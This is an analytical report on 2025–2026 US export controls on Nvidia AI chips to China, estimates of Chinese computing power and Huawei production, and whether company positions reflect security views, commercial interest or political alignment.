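The H200 is a bigger concession than its name suggests, because it does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20, though it reads memory only 1.2 times as fast. A Chinese company that replaced its H20s with H200s would mainly gain the ability to train models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, judged in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* that developers could use H200s to train frontier models throughout 2026. By November the chip was two generations behind Nvidia's newest, Rubin, according to 黃 (2026), in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*. The H200 was still well ahead of anything Huawei could sell.

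### How much computing power China has

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up every source of chips he could find in spring 2026 and converted the total into H100 equivalents, based on arithmetic speed. He took figures for legal imports and Chinese production mostly from company reports and Epoch AI estimates. He estimated the number of smuggled and rented chips by running simulations that drew the unknown quantities at random from plausible ranges.

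| Source of computing power | Median, in H100s | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100s' worth of AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the median for smuggled chips higher, at 660,000.

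In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino reached the same total by estimating demand. He estimated that Chinese AI services kept the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock and that training needed another 128,000. To allow for idle machines, he assumed that inference chips were busy 55 percent of the time and that only 20 percent of China's whole stock was working at any moment. This gave the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

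The two allowances probably count some idle chips twice, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Without the 55 percent step, Corvino's figures give about 1.8 million. He also warned that changing the 20 percent figure by one percentage point would move the total by roughly 186,000.

Official Chinese figures are somewhat lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites a total from a Chinese industry conference equal to about 800,000 H100s in June 2025, and a forecast by the market research firm IDC equal to about 1.05 million for the end of that year. Zakaria's figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to 1.36 million.

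According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time. Epoch left out smuggled and rented chips, so the figure doesn't cover all the computing power Chinese companies use.

Zakaria estimated that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the ban. Their combined computing power equalled that of 224,000 H100s, or 8 percent of his total, but their memory bandwidth was nearly three times that of all 650,000 Ascend 910Cs in his count. This supports Anthropic's view that the H20 mattered for running models, and it means that estimates in H100 equivalents understate what China lost in the April 2025 ban.

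H200 sales have so far added little to China's computing power. Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales up to October 2026 would correspond to about 130,000 chips, less than 5 percent of China's total. Much larger sales would matter more, since a million H200s would exceed Huawei's likely output in 2026. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American advantage in computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending mostly on how many chips Chinese companies wanted. It also warned that if supply was short, each H200 made for China would use memory and factory capacity that could have gone into Blackwell chips for American buyers.

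### What limits Huawei's production

Huang's argument that chip sales to China take business from Huawei holds only if Huawei has more chips to sell. In 2026 it apparently doesn't, because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the memory it could obtain:

- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity
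- 430,000 chips with Samsung memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled
- 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 chips with other smuggled memory

The total of 1.5 million is nearly double the 800,000 that Epoch estimated for 2025, and it matches what Huawei expected, according to the Wall Street Journal. Together, the chips would have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch expected Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of the range.

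Other forecasts differ more about the number of chips than about the conclusion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed a deliberately generous 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 and still arrived at 4 percent. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expected Chinese companies to ship a total of 2.12 million high-end chips, more than half of them made by Huawei.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave a more optimistic estimate for Chinese factories, which it said could make processors for tens of millions of chips a year if they used all their advanced capacity for Huawei. This is compatible with Epoch's estimate, because those processors would still need memory.

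Huawei has adapted its designs to the shortage. The Ascend 950PR, one version of its 2026 chip, uses the slower memory and is meant for processing a user's prompt, which depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed. *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, from Tom's Hardware, placed the 950PR between the H100 and the H200 in performance. That seems too generous, since Epoch put the 950 series at about half the H100's arithmetic speed with 8-bit numbers, and the 950PR's memory is less than half as fast as the H20's. Another version, the 950DT, matches the H20's memory speed, but Epoch did not expect it until the last quarter of 2026.

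This evidence supports Anthropic's position for the next two years or so, because a chip bought from Nvidia mostly adds to China's total instead of replacing one of Huawei's. Epoch expected the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out during 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huang's argument is stronger for 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch calculated that Chinese memory makers could supply enough for Huawei to produce the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s that year. This is only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it is four to six times all the computing power China is thought to have now, including what it rents. The forecast would reassure someone who worries about which country has more computing power, but not someone who worries about whether China can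 build a particular dangerous system.

Software also supports Huang's argument over the longer term. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch thinks Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, but describes how the gap could close. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's, they find the faults, and Huawei fixes them. Epoch thinks this process is at an early stage. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, noted in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that developers had begun to optimise models for Chinese chips.

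### What happened after the H20 ban

Nvidia lost a lot of business in China after April 2025, and Huawei gained some of it. The table combines IDC's figures for 2025, from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, with its figures for the first half of 2026, from TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The two sets are comparable only if IDC counted chips the same way both times.

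| Period | Nvidia chips shipped in China | Huawei chips shipped in China |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 1.2 million | Just over 300,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | About 1 million | About 500,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 678,000 | 572,000 |

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by up to 270,000, about half as much. Other Chinese companies also grew. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7 percent of the market and Cambricon had 5 percent. First-half revenue at Moore Threads, a smaller maker of graphics processors, rose by 147 percent to 1.74 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

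IDC's figures conflict with Huang's statement that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero. Nvidia reported few licensed sales in these periods, so IDC probably included weaker cards that need no licence. TrendForce (2026), another market research firm, expected Chinese companies to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market in 2026. This forecast is closer to Huang's account because it excludes the cheaper cards.

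Huawei's rapid growth in the months after the ban is the best evidence for the claim that export controls send it customers. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, some of which would probably have gone to Nvidia without the controls. Huawei's slower growth in the first half of 2026 was probably due more to the memory shortage than to a lack of buyers.

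It is hard to say how much of the shift the American ban caused, because Beijing was restricting purchases too. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) lists American restrictions, the need for Chinese import approval and Beijing's promotion of local chips among the causes. The Institute for Progress had argued that American sales would do little to slow Huawei's expansion, because China would create demand for Huawei's chips anyway. The H200s held up in Hong Kong support this argument, since American chips could take business from Huawei only to the extent that Beijing let them in.

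Despite the lost business, Nvidia spent 64 percent more on research and development in the quarter ending in July 2026 than a year earlier. No market figures yet cover the period since it stopped licensed shipments in November.

### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese developers say that a lack of computing power holds them back. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to Moonshot and other companies, makes this its main finding and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. Developers who want American chips have a reason to complain about shortages, but their companies have also paid up to about twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI, which is harder to explain if they had enough.

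Huang argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This applies better to inference, where thousands of separate conversations can run on separate machines, than to training, where all the chips work on one model and must constantly exchange results. Corvino thought China might have plenty of computing power to run models but still be short of the better chips it needs to train new ones.

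The shortage of computing power has not left Chinese models far behind, which suggests that computing power isn't decisive. *US vs China* cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percentage points, from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

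Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead. The difference in computing power would suggest a longer lead. Based on totals from Zakaria and Epoch, the rest of the world has about six times as much computing power as China. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, China would be about 16 months behind.

Several things could explain why the gap seems narrower. Models are trained by individual companies, and a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one training run while an American competitor uses most of its own to serve customers. American companies also withhold some of their best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, so comparisons of public models understate their lead. Chinese developers may have trained their models on the answers of American ones, as Anthropic alleges. Computing power may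 also matter less than Amodei thinks. The narrow gap counts against Anthropic's strongest claims about chips, but it isn't good evidence that chips don't matter, because the best Chinese developers had American chips.

### Whose chips trained the Chinese models

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. DeepSeek reported that the training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 2,000 H800s could complete in about two months. Zakaria estimated that China bought about 116,000 H800s before the limits tightened. The early controls therefore left Chinese companies with plenty of good chips for training 2024 models, so V3 is weak evidence about whether strict controls work.

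For newer models, renting has probably been more important than stockpiles. Renting is the largest source in Zakaria's count and also the least certain. He started from known projects, the biggest being a cluster for ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100s and an upper bound of 9 million. Cloud companies know how much they rent to Chinese customers but don't publish it.

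Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large-scale training, because data takes too long to travel over long distances. A reader objected that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. The objection is convincing, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building. Alibaba and ByteDance were also reportedly training their main models in Southeast Asia.

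Kimi K3 is the hardest case to judge. Stanciuc reports that a top White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came closest to the American ones in the summer of 2026, depended on hardware the controls were meant to block. Anthropic could cite this as proof that chips matter, while Huang could cite it as proof that controls don't keep chips from China.

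None of these sources shows what share of Chinese training ran on smuggled, stockpiled, rented or Chinese-made chips, but the best indications all suggest that Nvidia's share was large. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) distinguished the chips China buys from those it uses for its best models. Epoch AI observed that Chinese developers used more domestic chips but still chose Nvidia's when they could get them.

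The November 2026 rule on rented chips could be a better test, although chips that data centres already own will remain useful for years. Anthropic's account of the past two years will look right if BIS enforces the rule and Chinese models then fall further behind, while Huang's will look right if Chinese developers keep pace by using Huawei's chips.

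## Security views, commercial interest or political alignment: what explains the positions?

The evidence on chips is mixed enough that Huang and Amodei could both sincerely believe what they say. But each man's belief also suits his business, because Nvidia earns its money by selling chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that want to buy them. Both companies also need decisions from the White House. Their positions could come from their views on national security, commercial interest or a wish to stay close to the administration.

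### What each explanation predicts

A company that acts on its view of national security should hold its position even when it loses money or official favour by doing so. If it follows its commercial interest, it should oppose limits on what it sells, support limits on its competitors and say little when it has nothing to gain. If it wants to please the administration, its position should change when White House policy does. The H20 is a good test of this last explanation. The government restricted the chip in April 2025 and promised in July to license it, so a company that followed the White House would have praised both decisions.

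Security views, commercial interest and political alignment often lead to the same position, and people find it easier to believe things that make them money. The most useful cases for telling these motives apart are those in which a company had to choose between them.

The table shows where nine companies stood on five decisions. "Silent" means that a company took no clear public position.

| Company | Main stake | Diffusion rule | April 2025 H20 ban | H20 reopening | GAIN AI Act | H200 approval |
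|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sales to China, 13 percent of revenue before the ban | Opposed | Opposed | Supported | Opposed | Supported |
| AMD | $1.5 billion of expected revenue in 2025 | Asked for balance | Asked for balance | Applied for licences | Silent | Sought to sell a stronger chip |
| Anthropic | Needs chips, competes with Chinese developers | Supported | Supported | Opposed | Supported | Opposed |
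| OpenAI | Needs chips, competes with Chinese developers | Opposed the caps | Silent | Unclear | Silent | Silent |
| Microsoft | Buys chips and rents them out abroad | Opposed the caps | Silent | Silent | Supported | Silent |
| Amazon | Buys and makes chips, rents them out abroad | Silent | Silent | Silent | Supported in private | Silent |
| Google | Buys and makes chips, rents them out abroad | Criticised | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
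| Oracle | Buys chips and rents them out abroad | Opposed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Meta | Buys chips for its own models | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Companies that say nothing publicly may still lobby in private. Amazon would count as silent on the GAIN AI Act if the Wall Street Journal had not reported its conversations with Senate staff. Meta is the hardest company to place. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) noted that Meta had not published its proposals for the AI Action Plan, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had.

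### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia agreed with the Trump administration on four of the five decisions, and Anthropic agreed on only one. Nvidia's position hardly depended on who was president, however. Nvidia attacked the diffusion rule while Biden was still in office. In May 2025, soon after Trump's officials had stopped H20 exports, Huang called the controls a failure, and that autumn Nvidia fought a bill that Republican senators had sponsored. Its position on the H20 stayed the same when the government reversed its own. A wish to please the White House therefore explains little about what Nvidia wanted, though Huang's access to Trump may help explain why the company got so much of it.

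Nvidia's beliefs are harder to separate from its commercial interest, because in all five cases the policy it preferred was also the one that would let it sell more chips. Nvidia could have given some evidence of a security view by naming a chip too dangerous to sell to China, but it named none.

Nvidia made its first real concessions, on rented chips and tracking software, in the autumn of 2026. By then the Megaspeed affair had changed the mood in Congress. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, and that lawmakers were pushing at least four bills. Compromising at that point was consistent with Nvidia's own interest, because resisting had become dangerous and so little of its revenue came from licensed sales to China.

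AMD was also consistent, but milder. In a CNBC interview reported by Tom's Hardware, Lisa Su repeated her call for balance and said wide use of American technology would benefit American jobs. By January 2026, AMD already had licences for the MI308 and was seeking approval for the stronger MI325X, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). AMD's position fits commercial interest well. Su's moderate language may reflect the company's smaller stake in AI chips for China, or just her greater caution.

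### Microsoft and Amazon

In February 2025, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* asked the government to remove caps that would "interfere with a well-functioning economic market". Nine months later Microsoft was backing the GAIN AI Act, which would have set the order in which chipmakers served their customers. Those positions are hard to reconcile with a principled objection to government interference in the chip market, but both suited a company that buys chips and rents them out around the world. The caps limited Microsoft's sales abroad, while the bill would have moved it ahead of Chinese buyers and exempted its foreign data centres from licensing. investingLive (2025) also cited that exemption as a reason for Microsoft and Amazon to support the bill.

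Security views could also reasonably explain Microsoft's positions. The caps restricted allies, whereas the later version of GAIN was aimed at China and other countries of concern, so someone who wanted to trust allies and restrict adversaries could consistently oppose the first and support the second. But someone with that view would probably also have taken a position on the H20 and the H200, where the main question was whether China should get the chips at all. Microsoft took no public position on either, so its commercial interest in buying chips and renting them out explains its record better.

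Neither company was following the White House when it supported GAIN. Reuters reported that David Sacks was working against the bill, although Trump had taken no public position by mid-November. Amazon gave its support in private, which suggests that it saw some risk in speaking openly, either to its relations with the administration or to its supply of Nvidia chips.

### Why so many companies said nothing about the H20

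Fear of Trump could explain the silence for only part of 2025. Criticising the July reversal would have meant criticising the president. But in April his administration had just restricted the chip, and a company that agreed could have pleased the White House by saying so, yet OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google did not.

MacKenzie suspected fear of Nvidia in the GAIN debate, and that fear would explain both silences. But Google was just as quiet as the others, even though it makes its own AI chips and depends less on Nvidia than most.

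The companies may have had little at stake. They didn't sell H20s, and the April ban took no chips away from them. Cloud companies may even have gained from it, since Chinese customers who could not buy a chip at home could still rent one abroad. The lobbying reports provide some evidence of indifference. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) listed export controls among Anthropic's main subjects in the second quarter of 2026. Its list for OpenAI had copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, but not export controls.

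Indifference is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's position in 2025. The April ban was roughly what OpenAI had suggested in March, yet the company did not publicly welcome it, and by August Altman doubted that such controls worked. Of the large developers, OpenAI came closest to changing its position along with the White House, although Altman did not endorse the sales.

### Flattery and real changes of position

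Praise for Trump is poor evidence of political alignment because companies used it to ask for opposite things. Nvidia and Anthropic both praised his first administration, but Nvidia was asking for freer exports and Anthropic for stricter controls. Anthropic also suggested that its proposed agreements with foreign governments could fit Trump's America First Investment Policy. Microsoft wrote that Vice President JD Vance "got it right" in a speech about AI, and argued that the caps threatened Trump's goal of reducing the trade deficit.

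Bloomberg's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes visiting the White House and flattering the president as standard practice in the industry. This makes sense if officials are more receptive to people who praise them, but it is weak evidence of whether a company will change what it asks for.

OpenAI had asked only for amendments to the rule, but Altman applauded its rescission, while Microsoft kept asking for a revised version. OpenAI's change of position was fairly small, because rescission removed the caps it had most wanted to abolish.

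Anthropic changed a more important position when it stopped asking for the country caps. This brought it closer to the administration, which wanted to sell American AI to friendly countries. The change also suited Anthropic commercially, since it was considering data centres in other democracies. There was little point, too, in campaigning for a rule the government no longer enforced. Anthropic did not follow the administration when it moved towards Nvidia's position on chips for China.

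### Lobbying and donations

Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying. Most of the table's figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and a later count by the same campaign group. Anthropic's total for 2025 and Meta's for the 2026 quarter come from Axios.

| Company | Lobbying in 2025 | Lobbying in April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
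| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.99 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $16.62 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |

Meta and Alphabet spent the most on lobbying but took almost no public positions on chip exports to China. The spending totals cover all issues, from children's online safety to copyright, so they are a poor measure of how much a company cares about export controls.

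Changes in lobbying spending over time are more useful, especially for Nvidia, which spent nearly eight times as much in 2025 as the $640,000 it spent the year before. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Nvidia's spending tripled from $620,000 in the second quarter to $1.9 million in the third, when it was seeking its H20 licences and the GAIN AI Act appeared. AMD's spending rose from $1.1 million to $1.5 million in the same period. The $5 million that Senator Banks later accused Nvidia of spending to fight his bill is about what it spent lobbying on all subjects that year.

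Anthropic spent less on lobbying than Nvidia in 2025 but more in the second quarter of 2026. Relative to revenue, it spent more than ten times as much as Nvidia in 2025. Its lobbying budget had grown in almost every quarter since the end of 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, so the growth began before Trump returned to office. Anthropic also lobbied on cybersecurity, safety standards and defence purchases.

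All these sums are tiny compared with the money at stake. Huang thought China could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia, about 10,000 times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025. Companies can afford lobbying on this scale whether or not they believe their own arguments.

Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) suggested that donations to political groups, or to Trump's new White House ballroom, might have more influence than traditional lobbying because the White House was making most AI policy itself. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the ballroom, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife made a personal donation of $25 million to Trump's political action committee.

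Senator Warren suspected that Huang had gained the president's favour through a ballroom donation. DW reported that she alluded to a backroom arrangement between the two men shortly before Trump approved the H200. She also questioned Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon. Even if donations helped companies get a hearing, they can't explain what the companies asked for, because Microsoft and Amazon supported a bill that Nvidia was trying to block.

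The largest sums of political money had little to do with chips. Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI companies and investors, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025, about 20 times Nvidia's lobbying budget for the year. It aimed to oppose state AI regulation and elect candidates who favoured the industry, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

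### Sacks's attack on Anthropic

State regulation was also behind the administration's best-known attack on Anthropic. On 14 October 2025, responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that favour one's own company. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state rules that hurt start-ups. His complaint was not about chips.

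Clark called the attack perplexing and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

The California safety law that Anthropic supported weakens the accusation, because it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Sacks had interests too. Issue One found that he and his investment firm still held more than 400 stakes in AI-related companies that could benefit from a halt to state AI laws.

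A week after the attack, Amodei published a long reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He praised Vance's comments on AI, pointed to a $200 million defence agreement and listed several White House events that Anthropic's executives had attended. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treated the statement as an attempt to placate the administration, and much of it reads that way. But although he softened his tone, Amodei still opposed the chip sales to China that Trump was allowing. He wrote that the real risk to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves".

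In early December, Amodei went to Washington to repair relations, with export controls on the agenda. Huang was there the same week and discussed chip exports with Trump, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025). Trump approved H200 exports four days after Amodei's meetings, and Amodei publicly attacked the decision the next month.

Relations then got much worse. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether the company was a risk to the military's supply chain, and Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked memo (Fortune, 2026). In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access for everyone (Kahn, 2026). Commerce relaxed the controls about two weeks later. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

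Anthropic's position on chips does not explain all of this. Sacks complained about state laws, the Pentagon dispute concerned the company's safety limits, and Commerce said the controls on its models were for security reasons. Criticising Trump's chip sales probably hurt the company, but nobody has shown how much.

Anthropic's later behaviour is better evidence against political alignment as the explanation. The company had just seen how quickly the government could take its products off the market, yet by September 2026 it was supporting three chip bills that the White House opposed.

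### Chinese customers and Gulf money

In September 2025, Anthropic gave up some revenue by barring companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other places where it did not offer its services (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The ban applied wherever the customer operated, so a Chinese company could no longer buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive had discussed the cost with the Financial Times. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

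A loss of $300 million a year would have been a substantial cost, about 4 percent of the company's revenue at the $7 billion annual pace Amodei reported in October. According to Amodei, no other frontier lab had adopted such a ban. OpenAI and Google could have made similar security arguments.

The ban's true cost to Anthropic was probably smaller. The company had told the Commerce Department in April that a shortage of chips was limiting American labs, and a company short of chips can drop one customer and use the computing power to serve another. The ban also protected Anthropic's business, because the company worried that Chinese companies would use distillation to improve their models and "compete globally" with American firms. So the ban shows that Anthropic would accept some loss for its position on China, but the company also had commercial reasons for imposing it.

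Two months earlier, Anthropic had been less strict about money from other authoritarian governments. In a message to employees that WIRED obtained, Amodei wrote that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would enrich "dictators". He wrote that he was "not thrilled", but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the message with his earlier argument that democracies must be able to set the terms for powerful AI. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the move an ethical reversal.

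Amodei could accept Gulf investment and oppose chip exports to China without contradicting himself. He could consider China the greater danger, and an investor can profit from Anthropic without getting any control over its models. But the memo shows that the company will compromise on a stated principle when it needs capital badly enough. Its position on China has required a smaller financial sacrifice, since it gave up a few percent of its revenue and never had chips to sell there.

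### What Anthropic gains from strict controls

Chip controls could help Anthropic as a buyer. In its April 2025 comment, the company wrote that demand for advanced chips would probably exceed supply for years. It argued that export limits would force countries with AI ambitions to invest in American data centres, where Anthropic gets much of its computing power. Its need for chips has since grown enormously. Its filing for a stock market listing showed $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). With leases on that scale, Anthropic would benefit if fewer chips went to China and prices fell.

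Anthropic also has close financial ties to Amazon and Google, which make competing chips. In its filing, Anthropic projects that Amazon will own 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent after the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips and has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to Webull.

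Several facts weigh against the theory that the company was attacking Nvidia on its investors' behalf. If Nvidia can't sell to China, it has more chips to sell in America, where they compete with Google's and Amazon's. Chhabra asked senators to restrict strong chips from every manufacturer, which would include Google and Amazon. Their shares in the company generally carry no votes, and Founder LLC will hold a projected 50.1 percent of the voting power, according to the filing. Google took no public position on chip sales to China.

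The ties probably matter mainly because they make it easier for Anthropic to offend Nvidia. A start-up that relied entirely on Nvidia might share Amodei's views but keep quiet about them.

Export controls would help Anthropic's business most by weakening its Chinese competitors. If controls keep the next free model like Kimi K3 a year behind, Anthropic can charge more for Claude. Amodei's belief that compute decides who leads is older than this interest, since he was studying scaling laws at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. But he might have drawn a different conclusion about China if he had been selling chips.

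OpenAI, Google and Meta compete with Chinese models, as Anthropic does, and would also gain if China had fewer chips. If this commercial interest were enough to explain Anthropic's campaign, at least one of them should have publicly opposed the H20 or H200 sales, but none did. Either Anthropic takes the security danger more seriously than they do, or they share its view and were less willing to risk offending Trump and Nvidia. Both possibilities suggest that Anthropic's position on China rests on more than commercial interest.
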